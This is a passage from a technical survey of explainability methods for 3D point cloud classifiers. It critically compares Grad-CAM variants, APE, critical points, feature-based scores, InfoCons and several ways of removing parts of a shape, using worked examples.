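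The simplest version gives each point the value of its nearest centre, and a smoother one averages several nearby centres. Suppose a point on a chair leg lies at distance 1 from a centre with value 0.9, and at distance 2 from two centres with value 0.1. Copying gives the point 0.9, while an average weighted by one over the squared distance gives it 0.63. Neither figure is more correct, because the network computed no separate value for that point. Both versions can also spread a value across a gap, since the nearest centre to a point on one slat of a chair may sit on the next slat. *Towards Explainable LiDAR Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation via Gradient Based Target Localization* (Kuriyal and Kumar, 2024) uses the copying version for segmentation, in a method called pGS-CAM that adds up the gradients for whichever labelled points the user wants explained.

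A recent study of chicken meat shows how much Grad-CAM maps depend on the network's architecture. Pallerla, Bist and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone-Enabled Depth-Aware Transillumination Imaging for Detection of Chicken Breast Fillet Myopathies*, scanned 267 fillets with a phone and trained networks to grade a muscle defect as absent, mild or severe. They drew 45 Grad-CAM maps, one for each combination of five point-cloud networks, three fillets and three grades. PointNet++ produced scattered patches, while the other four networks, including versions of PointNet and DGCNN, mostly produced one smooth transition from the thick end of the fillet to the thin end.

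Pallerla and colleagues attribute the patches to the 128 centres. Each point takes the value of its centre, so the fillet has at most 128 distinct values, and neighbouring points with different centres can differ sharply. But a coarse map can still look smooth. One of the networks with smooth maps, a transformer, divides the fillet into only 32 regions. These regions are compact, and when the values change slowly along the fillet, 32 steps are enough to look like a continuous ramp.

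They also take a smooth map as a sign that the network has learned a consistent pattern, but their own results count against this. One of the four networks with smooth maps, a PointNet trained on the shapes alone, graded 32% of the test fillets correctly, about the same as guessing among three grades. Its precision and recall are what one would expect if it gave every fillet the same grade.

Such a network can still produce a tidy map because the formula uses the same weights α for every point, and PointNet computes a point's features as a continuous function of its position. Nearby points therefore get similar values, whether or not the network has learned anything.

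Some of the 45 maps were blank, most often the map for the fillet's true grade. A map is blank when the weighted sum is zero or negative at every point, because the ReLU then sets every value to zero. The network may still give that grade a high score, for instance because of constants in its last layers that don't depend on the points. A blank map is easy to mistake for a software fault or a sign that the shape didn't matter.

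### APE's two loops

Tayyub and colleagues' alternative to interpolation is Accumulated Piecewise Explanations, or APE. It obtains values for the missing points by running the network again without the points that already have one. The algorithm consists of one loop inside another:

1. Run the classifier on the current cloud and compute Grad-CAM values for the points that survive to the last feature layer.
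2. Store those values and drop those points from the cloud.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on what is left until every point has a value. Join all the values into one map and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
4. Restore the cloud, drop the points with the lowest values for good, and go back to step 1.
5. When no points remain, give each point the largest weighted value that it received in any round.

Steps 1 to 3 are the inner loop, which exists to fill the gaps. For PointNet++ with 1,024 points and 128 surviving centres, it takes eight passes. For PointNet and DGCNN every point survives to the last feature layer, so it takes one. Steps 4 and 5 form the outer loop, which Tayyub and colleagues run for every network in order to refine the map. If ℓₚ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the value of point *p* in round *i*, and there are λ rounds, the final value is

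$$\ell_p=\max_{i=1,\dots,\lambda} w_i\,\ell_p^{(i)}$$

They set the weights *w*ᵢ and the number of points to drop in each round by trial. The published pseudocode omits the restoring of points in step 4, so anyone who implements the method from it has to add that step. Without it, the inner loop empties the cloud before the next line drops more points from it.

The inner loop drops a point because it has a value, however high, while the outer loop drops a point because its value is low. Both loops drop a point by moving it to the centre of the shape, which is not quite the same as removing it.

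### Values from altered shapes

A centre's feature in PointNet++ summarises a whole group of neighbouring points, and the strongest evidence in the group may come from one of the other points. APE assigns all of the group's evidence to the centre. This makes it doubtful that the inner loop gives "an exact contribution estimate for each point", unlike interpolation, as Tayyub and colleagues say.

The passes also have different inputs, and only the first uses the complete shape. By the eighth, seven eighths of the points have been removed, and the network may not assign the sparse remainder to the same class. APE nevertheless joins the raw values from all eight passes as though they were on one scale. If the gradients grow as the shape thins out, points that get their values in later passes will look more important for that reason alone.

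The order also depends on the shape, because PointNet++ chooses each centre as the point farthest from those already chosen. Tips and corners are therefore likely to get their values early, from a nearly intact shape, and points in between to get theirs later. With interpolation, by contrast, all the values come from the prediction that the user asked about, but most points only get theirs from a neighbour.

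The outer loop makes the final map reflect the original prediction less closely. Tayyub and colleagues give the example of a table classified by PointNet. One leg stood out when the table was complete, but all four did after they dropped 75% of the points, and the merged map highlights all four. They consider this a better explanation because they think the unimportant points had been suppressing important ones.

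This has some merit, because a network that could recognise a table by any of its legs might rely mostly on one, and a map of that one leg would hide the spare evidence in the others. Plain gradients similarly miss the evidence in tabletops, where each point has hundreds of substitutes. But this example doesn't show that the other legs were substitutes. The outer loop drops the least important points, so the first leg was still there when the others were highlighted. Dropping that leg would have tested whether the network could use the other three instead.

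Taking the maximum hides whether a value came from the complete table or the remnant. Suppose a point on the second leg scores 0.2 on the complete table and 0.9 once most of the table has gone. With equal weights, the merged map gives it 0.9, the same as a point that scored 0.9 from the start. Rescaling adds to the problem. If each round's map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before the merge, as Tayyub and colleagues' description suggests, the top point of every round starts at 1, even in a round where the network barely recognises the object.

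So the merged map collects the points that mattered to the target class at some stage while the shape was disappearing. This could be worth knowing, but it doesn't explain the classification of the original table. The map with one red leg is the better candidate for that, though it looks less sensible. Tayyub and colleagues present the symmetry of their maps as an advantage, and a table with four red legs does match what a person would expect. But if the network used only one leg, the symmetry makes the map less faithful, even though it looks more plausible.

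### Smooth parts and grainy points

APE's maps colour broad, connected regions, such as the nose, wingtips and tail of an airplane or the corners of a table. Tayyub and colleagues compared them with two methods that work directly on the input points. Plain gradients picked out a handful of points and left nearly all the others at the bottom of the scale. The PC saliency maps of Zheng and colleagues spread their values more widely but looked grainy, with high and low points side by side. Tayyub and colleagues accept that those maps find important individual points, but argue that people learn more, and trust the result more, when the colours follow parts that have names. They support this argument with deletion tests and a human study.

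Part of the contrast comes from where each method takes its gradients. An input gradient measures the effect of moving one point slightly, which can vary a lot between neighbouring points. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all points, which removes this variation. The smoothness is therefore a property of the method, as the fillets also suggest, and is not evidence that a network represents shapes in terms of parts such as wings and legs.

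APE mostly gives high scores to extremities and edges and low scores to flat surfaces, much as Gupta and colleagues found with gradients on PointNet++. Tayyub and colleagues say this is expected because flat surfaces lack the geometric detail that separates one class from another. But their own maps of a chair for PointNet and PointNet++ both highlight mainly the seat, a flat surface.

DGCNN concentrates on the back of the chair instead, and Tayyub and colleagues suggest that this helps it tell chairs from sofas and so explains its higher accuracy. They do not test this idea. One test would be to remove the backs from a set of chairs and count how many DGCNN then classifies as sofas or as something else.

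## Max-pooling, critical points and feature-based scores

Input gradients and Grad-CAM both work backwards from the class score through the network. In PointNet, the path back to the points goes through max-pooling. If max-pooling discards all of a point's values, that point's input gradient is exactly zero, even if the values were close to the maximum. Some researchers therefore score points by their features instead of gradients.

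### Four points and three features

Suppose a cloud has only four points, and PointNet computes only three features for each:

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| P2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| P3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| P4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | |

Max-pooling outputs the bottom row. P1 supplies the first and third values and P2 the second, so P1 and P2 are the critical points. P3 has the second-highest value in every column, so it supplies none of the maxima. If it moves slightly and its third feature rises from 0.6 to 0.61, the maximum is still 0.7 and the class score doesn't change. Its gradient is therefore zero, the same as for P4, whose values are well below the maximum in every column.

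Without P1, however, the maxima would be 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, and P3 would supply two of them. So a zero gradient means that small movements of the point have no effect on this score, but the point may still carry evidence.

Qi and colleagues proved a general version of this. For a shape *S* with critical points *C*, there is a larger set *N* such that

$$f(T)=f(S)\quad\text{whenever}\quad C\subseteq T\subseteq N$$

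Any cloud *T* that keeps all the critical points, and adds only points whose features exceed none of the maxima, gets the same score. To draw *N*, they fed the network points from throughout a cube around the object and kept those where no feature exceeded the shape's maximum for that feature. In their pictures, the critical points form a rough skeleton of the object, and *N* is a thicker version of it.

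### Enough, but not necessary

The theorem guarantees that the critical points are enough to reproduce the score, but it leaves open whether the network could still classify the shape correctly without them. *Learning to Sample* (2018), which trains a network to pick small samples of points for a classifier, reports results on both questions.

In a PointNet without the alignment networks, an average of 429 of the 1,024 points in a ModelNet40 test shape were critical. The classifier's accuracy was 87.3% on complete clouds, 86.3% on only the 256 points that supplied the maximum value for the most features, and 81.2% on 256 evenly spread points. With only 64 points, accuracy was higher on evenly spread points (49.4%) than on the points that supplied the most maximums (45.6%), perhaps because the latter cluster together and leave whole parts of the shape empty.

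The opposite experiment removed every critical point and kept the others. The full PointNet's accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.7%, and the paper concludes that "the critical set is not that critical". When Qi and colleagues randomly removed half the input points for a simpler PointNet, its accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points. The two experiments used different networks and removed different numbers of points, but their results give no evidence that removing critical points does more harm than removing random ones.

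*Learning to Sample* attributes this to redundancy. The pooled vector has 1,024 numbers to distinguish 40 classes, so many different vectors lead to the same class. Each winner also usually has a runner-up like P3 close to it, with nearly the same features.

This is a reason for caution about claims that other methods confirm the importance of critical points. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) searched for the fewest points that could be altered to make PointNet misclassify a shape. About 50% of the points it found were critical, and 80% were either critical or among the five nearest points to a critical one. But if about 42% of all points are critical, as in *Learning to Sample*, randomly chosen points would score about 42% on the first measure. They would score about 93% on the second if critical points were scattered evenly over the shape. Critical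 points are not scattered evenly, so the 93% is probably too high, but without a random baseline the paper cannot show that the overlap is meaningful.

Critical points also reflect only the first part of the network. As Tan and Kotthaus point out in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (2021), several layers follow the pooling, and a list of critical points doesn't show how those layers use the pooled values. A point might supply the maximum for ten features that hardly affect the score. This may be why Zheng and colleagues reduced PointNet's accuracy less by dropping the points that supplied the most maxima than by dropping points chosen with their gradient-based saliency map.

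### How many gradients are zero

Levi and Gilboa turned the example of P3 into a general result. If a cloud has *N* points, the network pools *F* features, and *N* is larger than *F*, at least *N* − *F* points have zero gradient. The proof needs only a few steps:

1. The pooled vector has *F* values, and each comes from one point.
2. At most *F* different points can therefore supply a value.
3. A point that supplies none can move slightly without changing any maximum, so the pooled vector and every class score stay the same.
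4. At least *N* − *F* points are in this position.

For a dense scan of 10,000 points and a network with 1,024 pooled features, this means at least 8,976 zeros. For the usual benchmark shape of 1,024 points, *N* − *F* is 0, so the result does not guarantee any zeros.

Many points in a 1,024-point cloud still have zero gradient because one point can supply the maximum for many features. If 429 points supply the maxima for all 1,024 features, the other 595 have zero gradient. The bound is reached only when each feature takes its maximum from a different point, and real shapes are far from that.

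In *Adaptive Hierarchical Down-Sampling for Point Cloud Classification*, Nezhadarya, Taghavi and colleagues (2019) use the fact that some points supply the maximum for more features than others. Their layer downsamples a cloud inside the network by keeping only the points that supply at least one maximum, ranked by the sum of the pooled values each one supplies. A weighted version repeats each point once for every feature whose maximum it supplies, so a point that supplies ten is less likely to be dropped than one that supplies two. *Synthetic LiDAR Data Generation and Deterministic Downsampling for Point Cloud Classification* (2026) considers the layer for classifiers that run on small devices. It names as the main drawback that the choice of points depends on the task the network has learned, but this dependence would be an advantage in an explanation.

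The proof also assumes that moving one point changes only that point's features. This holds for the basic PointNet but not for the full version, which has two alignment networks that each pool 1,024 features over all the points. A point that supplies no maximum in the main pooling step may supply one in an alignment network, where moving it can change the alignment matrix and therefore the features of every other point. A zero gradient is guaranteed only for points that supply no maximum in any of the three pooling steps. The guaranteed number of such points falls to *N* − 3*F*, which is positive only for clouds of at least 3,073 points.

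Networks that mix neighbouring points weaken the effect further. In DGCNN, a point that supplies no maximum can still affect the score by changing the features of a neighbour that does. DGCNN also combines max-pooling with average-pooling, which gives every point a small share in the pooled features. In Levi and Gilboa's airplane example, the gradients at the base of the wing are exactly zero in PointNet but only low in DGCNN.

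### Adding up the features

Levi and Gilboa's remedy is to score each point before pooling takes place. They call it Feature-Based Interpretability, or FBI, and it is simply the sum of the absolute values of a point's features:

$$\mathrm{FBI}(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{F}\big|X_F(i,k)\big|$$

Here *X*_F(*i*, *k*) is the *k*-th feature of point *i*. In the table of four points, P1 scores 1.8, P3 1.5, P2 1.2 and P4 0.6. P3 no longer ties with P4, and it even scores higher than P2, which is a critical point.

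*Critical Points ++* (Levi and Gilboa, 2023) proposed two graded versions of PointNet's yes-or-no definition of a critical point. The discrete measure counts the features for which a point supplies the maximum, as *Learning to Sample* had already done. The soft measure is the sum that Levi and Gilboa renamed FBI a year later.

FBI's main attraction is that its maps are smooth. The critical points of a shape look scattered because a critical point is often next to one that supplies none of the max-pooled values. Finer sampling makes this worse, since the label still jumps from one to zero between two neighbours, but over a shorter distance. Levi and Gilboa argue that importance shouldn't change so abruptly. If the single point at the tip of a cone disappears, the cone keeps its shape and the points just below take over the tip's role, so they should score nearly as high as the tip.

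The argument is reasonable, but it concerns a different question. Levi and Gilboa acknowledge that FBI measures a point's potential to contribute, not its actual contribution to this prediction. P3 has potential because it would matter if P1 were missing, but P1 is present, and the network would have given the same score without P3. Smoothness also doesn't show that a map is right. As with Grad-CAM, PointNet's maps would be smooth even if the network's weights were random.

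FBI is also very fast. Levi and Gilboa report 0.003 milliseconds per shape, compared with 6 to 15 for a gradient, depending on the network, and at least 500 for LIME. The FBI figure must exclude running the classifier, because PointNet alone took about a millisecond per shape on the graphics card that Qi and colleagues used. *InfoCons* includes the classifier's run in its comparison on DGCNN and reports 0.01 seconds for the soft measure and 0.05 for a single gradient pass, a fivefold speedup rather than a thousandfold one. But a robot has to run its classifier anyway, so computing an FBI map adds almost no time.

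### One map for every class

FBI is simple, but it ignores everything after the pooling step. The features before pooling are the same whether the user asks about "chair" or "stool", so the map is the same too. Grad-CAM instead multiplies each feature by a weight that depends on the class. When no feature is negative, FBI gives the same map as Grad-CAM with every weight set to one.

For the four points, suppose the later layers compute the score for "chair" as twice the second pooled value minus the third, which gives 2 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.9. Removing P2 lowers the score to 0.3. Removing P1 raises it to 1.0, because P1 supplied evidence against "chair". Removing P3 or P4 doesn't change the score. P2 is the only point that supports the class, yet FBI ranks it third. Counting wins also ranks P1 above P2, because P1 has two wins and P2 has one.

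Taking absolute values causes another problem in networks whose features can be negative. A large negative value raises a point's FBI as much as a large positive one, although max-pooling will rarely select it.

FBI can still do well in practice. In Levi and Gilboa's deletion test, it beat the other methods on three of four networks. A point with many large features is likely to have the maximum value for some of them, and the layers after pooling will probably use some of those values. But this depends on the network. In PointNet++, *InfoCons* found that the points with the largest average features were not the ones that should count as critical, and that removing the points with the lowest scores made accuracy fall quickly.

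High-scoring points aren't always evidence for the right class, either. Levi and Gilboa tested networks trained on clean shapes on ModelNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted shapes, and found that the networks gave stray points larger features than real ones. In the earlier paper, they used this to make classifiers more robust. They ran the network once to count how many features each point supplied the maximum for, removed the points with the highest counts, and classified the rest. With DGCNN, which they had trained to accept 256 to 1,024 points, accuracy on clean shapes fell from 92.6% to 91.6%, while average error on corrupted shapes fell by about 31%.

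A feature-based map that highlights a stray point with extreme features may well be faithful, because such a point supplies many of the maxima. On scanned chairs from ScanObjectNN, the soft measure highlighted the tips of the legs, the support and some conspicuous scanning errors, but mostly left out the patches of floor. Levi and Gilboa's explanation is that the network had already seen flat bases on bookshelves and other objects in ModelNet40, so the floor produced no unusual features.

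### Turning the shape

A chair is still a chair after a rotation, and its heat map should ideally rotate with it. Levi and Gilboa measured how far each point's FBI changed when they turned the shape:

$$\delta_i=\frac{\big|\mathrm{FBI}_i^{\text{rotated}}-\mathrm{FBI}_i^{\text{original}}\big|}{\mathrm{FBI}_i^{\text{original}}}$$

They averaged this over points, shapes and degrees of rotation for five networks: PointNet; DGCNN; LGR-Net, which is designed to be unaffected by rotation; GDANet, which treats contours and flat areas separately; and RPC, which combines the most robust components of earlier networks.

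| Network | Accuracy on rotated shapes | Average change in FBI |
|---|---|---|
| LGR-Net | 91.1% | 1% |
| GDANet | 78.8% | 52% |
| DGCNN | 78.5% | 174% |
| RPC | 76.8% | 215% |
| PointNet | 59.1% | 2,873% |

The networks rank in the same order in both columns, which supports Levi and Gilboa's view that stable features correlate with stable predictions. But the relation is loose, since the change in FBI is more than three times as large for DGCNN as for GDANet, while their accuracies differ by only 0.3 percentage points.

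PointNet's figure is so large partly because the measure averages percentage changes, so a few points that start near zero can dominate it. A point whose FBI rises from 0.01 to 0.30, for example, counts as a change of 2,900%. The measure also depends on the size of the scores rather than their order. If a rotation doubled every point's FBI, δ would be 100%, but the heat map would look the same once the software rescaled its colours. Comparing the rankings of the points before and after the rotation would have been a better test of whether the maps change.

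The table is evidence about the networks, not about FBI. LGR-Net uses rotation-invariant descriptions of the shape, so rotating the shape barely changes the network's features or any score that sums them. This would hold even if the classifier used none of the high-scoring points.

Levi and Gilboa also used FBI to map bottles and cones, which look the same from every side. A DGCNN trained on ModelNet40 labels gave its highest scores to the front of these shapes. Two versions of DGCNN that learned without labels, one by filling in hidden parts of shapes and one by matching shapes to pictures, gave nearly symmetrical scores. Because the shapes themselves are symmetrical, the imbalance in the first network's map must come from its features. Levi and Gilboa suspect that most cups in the training data have their handles at the front, and that the network therefore learned to give that side more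 weight. They didn't test this explanation, for example by retraining the network on randomly rotated cups.

### Learning which points to keep

*InfoCons* trains a second network to find the critical part of a shape. It criticises critical points and their graded versions for ignoring the layers after pooling, and its own method includes those layers during training.

The classifier stays fixed. For a chosen layer, the second network, or explainer, takes the features *z* of all the points and outputs a mask *m̂*, which contains a number between 0 and 1 for every feature of every point. The classifier then continues from the masked features. The explainer should let through as little as possible while the classifier still predicts the right class. A point's attribution is the average of its mask values.

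The training goal comes from a theory called the information bottleneck. With *C* as the part of shape *x* that gets through, and *y* as the class, the goal is

$$\max_{C}\; I(C,y)-\beta\, I(x,C)$$

The mutual information *I* measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The first term rewards a part from which the class is easy to predict, and the second, weighted by β, penalises a part that retains a lot of detail about the shape. The best choice would be the complete shape if there were no penalty, and an empty part if β were too large. Neither term can be computed directly, so the explainer is trained with the classifier's usual prediction loss in place of the first and a measure of how far the output is from a fixed random distribution in place of the second.

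The simplest version multiplies the features by the mask, which sets a masked point's features to zero. This works for PointNet, where each point's features describe only that point and about 62% of the values are already zero. In PointNet++ and DGCNN, almost no values are zero, and nearly every point received a high score. These networks mix neighbouring points, so setting one point's features to zero also removes information about its neighbours and harms the prediction. The explainer therefore learns to keep nearly every point.

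The full method therefore replaces what it masks with random noise:

$$\hat z_i=\hat m_i\odot z_i+(1-\hat m_i)\odot\varepsilon_i$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. The noise ε has the same mean and standard deviation as the features of the shape's points. Suppose a feature averages 3.0 on a chair, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one point has the value 4.0. Masking that point with zero gives a value six standard deviations below the average, which the later layers have probably never received. Masking it with noise gives a typical value, such as 2.8 or 3.3, and removes what was special about the point.

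According to *InfoCons*, the noise roughly restores the neighbours' information, so that only the information about the point itself is lost. This seems too generous, because the mean and spread describe the features in general, so the noise for a point on a chair leg contains nothing specific to its neighbours on that leg. A more cautious reading is that the noise keeps the features in their normal range, which lets the explainer hide a point without disrupting the rest of the network. That would be enough to explain why the maps became more selective.

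### What a trained explainer explains

The explainer for DGCNN has 2.4 million parameters, comparable in size to the classifiers it explains (the full PointNet has 3.5 million). It trains on the whole training set for about an hour, and each classifier requires its own explainer. Once trained, an explainer produces each map in a single pass.

The explainer is fast but less faithful, because once trained it computes its mask from the features alone, without checking how the classifier responds to the given shape. The layers after pooling influenced what the explainer learned from thousands of other shapes, but they are not used to compute the individual map. The map therefore predicts which points usually matter in shapes with such features. This prediction may be good for an ordinary chair, but it is least reliable for unusual shapes, which are often the ones an engineer wants explained.

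The explainer doesn't take a class as input either, so like FBI it produces one map per shape. In one of the paper's examples, DGCNN mistakes a plant for a flower pot and the map highlights the pot. That plausibly explains the error, but the method can't produce a separate map for "plant" to compare it with. It is also unclear what the explainer learned to preserve, because the paper describes *y* as the model's decision in one place and as the correct label in another. If training used the correct labels, the explainer learned which points lead to the right answer, which is a poor guide to why the network gave a wrong one.

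The explainer might also do some of the classifying itself. It receives the features of all the points at once and is trained to make the classifier output the right class. It could therefore recognise a chair and pass on whichever features push the classifier towards "chair", whether or not the classifier relied on them for the intact shape. Deleting the highlighted points from the original cloud partly guards against this. In that test on DGCNN, InfoCons came second to a version of LIME.

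The results also depend on β and the layer to mask, both of which the user must choose. The paper judges β partly by the variance of the scores, treating high variance as a sign of a good map. Strong contrasts make a map easier to read, but a network that uses most of the shape should have a map with weak contrasts. The paper advises masking the deepest layer that keeps more than 256 points. Three of the eight classifiers it tests don't meet this condition, including two with only 64 points, whose scores have to be interpolated back to the full cloud. For one of the three, a transformer called PCT, none of the settings shown for β or the explainer's size produced a recognisable part.

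Some of these problems would disappear if the explainer were trained only on the shape it had to explain. The paper does this once, for a detector that had missed a car in a street scan, because training on the full set of scans would have taken too much computation. After 60 training steps on that one scan, the explainer's map highlighted a short strip of ground under the car. Doing the same for a shape classifier would be slower than a single pass, but the mask would depend on how the classifier responds to that shape.

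## What it means to remove part of a shape

*InfoCons* hides a point by replacing its features inside the network. Most other methods alter the shape itself and run the whole network again, as do deletion tests. However researchers remove a chair's leg, the network then has to classify a new shape. That shape may be ordinary, such as a chair with three legs, or it may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the network was trained on. If it is off-distribution, the score may fall because the input is strange rather than because the leg is gone.

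### Emptying voxels

As Gupta and colleagues point out, a voxel grid records free space as well as occupied space and has no third value for "unknown". The obvious way to remove a chair's leg, setting its cells to "empty", therefore gives the network a complete description of a three-legged chair. The resulting score shows how the network classifies such a chair, which may differ from how it would classify a chair whose fourth leg was hidden.

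The cut also creates new geometry. Removing a block from a thick seat leaves a notch with flat walls and sharp edges if the grid fills the inside of the object, or a hole with a hollow behind it if the grid marks only the surface. Voxel networks seem to be sensitive to edges and corners, so the new ones may change the score by themselves. Emptying cells also can't remove evidence that consists of empty space. For example, removing a drilled hole from a machine part requires filling cells in.

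Gupta and colleagues used a grid with every cell emptied as the baseline for integrated gradients. A network's class probabilities for this grid still add up to one, so with 40 classes at least one of them gets 2.5% or more, even though the grid looks neutral to a person. Gupta and colleagues don't report the network's output for the empty grid, so we don't know which class gets the highest probability or how high it is.

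### Moving points to the centre

A point has no value that means "empty", so Zheng and colleagues remove a point by moving it to the centre of the shape. They argue that the outer points define the shape, and that points at the centre should hardly affect recognition because the centre is in the same place for every object once all the clouds share an origin.

For PointNet, we can work out exactly what the move does. All the moved points have the same coordinates *c*, and therefore the same features *h*(*c*). If *x*′ stands for the points that stay, max-pooling gives

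$$\max\Big(\max_i h(x'_i),\; h(c)\Big)$$

Moving 500 points to the centre thus has the same effect as deleting them and adding a single point there. The added point changes the maxima only if one of its features is larger than the same feature at every remaining point. In the earlier example of four points, deleting P1 left the maxima 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. If a point at the centre has the features 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, moving P1 there instead gives 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, and the 0.5 comes from the added point rather than the remaining shape.

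The pile of points at the centre can matter more in DGCNN, because its average-pooling counts every copy. If half the points are at the centre, they supply half the values in the average. The pile also makes the shape unusual. A cup, for instance, gains a dense speck floating in its hollow, and Zheng and colleagues note that natural point clouds usually have no points at the centre.

They checked the substitution on thousands of pairs of clouds. In one cloud of each pair they deleted 100 of the 1,024 points, and in the other they moved the same 100 to the centre. PointNet gave both clouds the same label in more than 95% of pairs, whether they chose the points at random, by distance or with their own saliency map. The agreement for random points is weak evidence, because PointNet classifies most shapes correctly without them and the labels would usually match anyway. The agreement for points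 chosen with the saliency map is better evidence, because losing those points substantially harms classification. But the check covers only one network and about a tenth of the points, and it compares only labels, so the scores could have differed considerably.

Tayyub and colleagues write that moving points to the centre, as both loops of APE do, neutralises their effect "to a high degree". But by the last pass of the inner loop on PointNet++, far more of the points are at the centre than in Zheng and colleagues' check.

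### Discarding points

Tan and Kotthaus remove part of a shape by deleting its points from the list, which shortens the input. PointNet can handle the shorter input because max-pooling works on any number of points. They object to replacing the coordinates with zeros or averages because both leave a lump of overlapping points, and it is then impossible to tell whether the missing part or the lump changed the score.

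Discarding points leaves the outline of the gap, so it is too strong to say, as they also do, that discarding completely wipes out the information in the removed part. If a round patch disappears from a tabletop, the remaining points still trace its rim. The gap is also ambiguous, unlike an emptied voxel, because the list of points is the same whether the object has a hole or the scanner missed that area. Many real scans have missing pieces, so networks trained on them may handle discarded points better than networks trained on complete CAD models.

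Some networks can't accept very short lists of points. PointNet++ and PointConv need more than 512 points for their first sampling step, and DGCNN needs more than 20 to find each point's neighbours. In *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing*, Shen, Ren and colleagues (2021) computed Shapley values for regions of a point cloud, which requires the network's output for fragments as small as a single region. They therefore moved the hidden points to the centre, and did so for every network to keep the comparison fair.

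On PointNet, the choice between discarding and replacing points seems to make little difference. When Tan and Kotthaus added discarding to their basic surrogate method, its flipping score changed from 0.598 to 0.593 with 15% of the points removed, and from 0.341 to 0.345 with 50% removed. This fits the formula above, in which points at the same location count as one. A network with average pooling would be a harder test.

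### Smoothing a part away

Chen and colleagues observe that a moved point is still part of the cloud, wherever it goes, and still contributes to the shape. They therefore try to make a part featureless instead of absent. Each round of their smoothing has two steps:

$$p'_i=p_i+\lambda(h_i-p_i),\qquad p''_i=p'_i-\mu(h'_i-p'_i)$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the nearest position to point *p*ᵢ on a plane fitted to its neighbours, and *h*′ᵢ is the corresponding position for the moved point. The first step (λ = 0.7) flattens the surface, and the second (μ = 1) prevents shrinking. Each shape goes through 80 rounds. For objects that are already flat, such as a curtain, another version of the algorithm rounds off the outline, so the curtain becomes a disc.

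Smoothing only part of a shape takes more care, because moving a point straight towards its final place on the sphere could create sharp, off-distribution structures. Chen and colleagues instead save ten stages of the smoothing and, for each point, blend the stages closest to the amount of smoothing it needs.

Smoothing keeps all the points and leaves each part roughly where it was, with its bulk but without its edges. The fully smoothed shape is a sphere, which has constant curvature but is still a shape, so smoothing could remove little of the evidence from an object such as a round lampshade. Chen and colleagues themselves hope for better definitions of a "non-informative" point cloud.

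After many rounds, even the middle of a flat panel bulges along with everything else. This may be why their method could highlight the flat floor of a tent, where Zheng and colleagues' map picked out points along the tent's frame. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on PointConv in a deletion test, once by smoothing the highest-ranked points and once by deleting them. The figures are average class scores during the removal, so lower is better:

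| Map | Smoothing points | Deleting points |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.221 | 0.407 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.260 | 0.279 |

Each map does better under the kind of removal it was designed for. A deletion test therefore partly measures how well a map suits the test's removal operation, and a single operation can't show which of these maps is more faithful. In the reverse test, which restores the highest-ranked points first, Chen and colleagues' map did better with both operations, by 0.450 to 0.422 with smoothing and by 0.522 to 0.498 with whole points.

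### Borrowed patches

Xing and Lagniez (2026), in *MiSS*, look for a smallest set of regions that is enough to preserve a prediction. To hide a region, they replace it with a patch from another object. They reject deleting the region because that changes the size of the input, and setting it to zero because that creates artificial points at the origin and holes in the shape.

The patches come from 32 training shapes. Each patch has as many points as the region it replaces. The program resizes the patch to fit, places it at the region's centre, and adds a small random rotation and shift. Because the patches are random, the program repeats the process many times and records how often the prediction stays the same.

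Replacing a region with a patch from another object avoids both the hole and the pile of points. But it keeps more of the original than the other methods do, because the patch has the same position, approximate size and number of points as the region it replaces. If a leg from another chair replaces a chair's leg, the chair still has four legs and the prediction should stay the same. The original leg then looks unnecessary, although the network may need a leg there. A patch from an airplane's wing could instead add evidence for "airplane". The patches are plausible pieces of objects, but they may not form a plausible whole. Xing and Lagniez acknowledge that their results hold only for the kind of replacement they chose.

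### Deriving the PC saliency map

Removing each point in turn from a cloud of 1,024 takes 1,024 runs of the network, and testing every combination is impossible. Zheng and colleagues instead use a derivative to estimate the effect of removal. They calculate it for the move towards the centre, which is gradual, because deletion is all or nothing and so has no derivative.

Let *r*ᵢ be the distance of point *x*ᵢ from the centre *c*. When the point moves along the line through the centre, its *j*-th coordinate changes at the rate (*x*ᵢⱼ − *c*ⱼ)/*r*ᵢ. By the chain rule, the training loss *L* changes at the rate

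$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}\,\frac{x_{ij}-c_j}{r_i}$$

A small step δ towards the centre therefore changes the loss by −δ ∂*L*/∂*r*ᵢ. If the loss rises, the point was helping the prediction, so −∂*L*/∂*r*ᵢ could already serve as its score. Zheng and colleagues then replace the distance with a rescaled one, ρᵢ = *r*ᵢ^(−α), whose derivative with respect to *r*ᵢ is −α*r*ᵢ^(−α−1). Applying the chain rule again gives

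$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \rho_i}=\frac{\partial L/\partial r_i}{d\rho_i/dr_i}=-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\,r_i^{1+\alpha}$$

The factor 1/α is the same for every point, so they drop it and get the PC saliency score:

$$s_i=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\,r_i^{1+\alpha}$$

Suppose two points both have ∂*L*/∂*r* = −0.2, one at distance 0.5 from the centre and the other at distance 1. With α = 1, the inner point scores 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05 and the outer point scores 0.2 × 1² = 0.2. The outer point gets four times the score, although moving either point inward by the same small distance would raise the loss by the same amount.

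One factor of two in this gap is reasonable, because the outer point has twice as far to travel. A linear estimate of the whole move to the centre gives 0.1 for the inner point and 0.2 for the outer one. The other factor of two comes only from the rescaling. Zheng and colleagues introduced α for flexibility and set it to 1 because that worked well in their point-dropping experiments, so this extra weight on outer points doesn't follow from the idea of removal.

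The formula uses the loss for the correct label. For a misclassified shape, the map therefore shows which points support that label and doesn't directly explain the classifier's wrong answer.

### Dropping two hundred points

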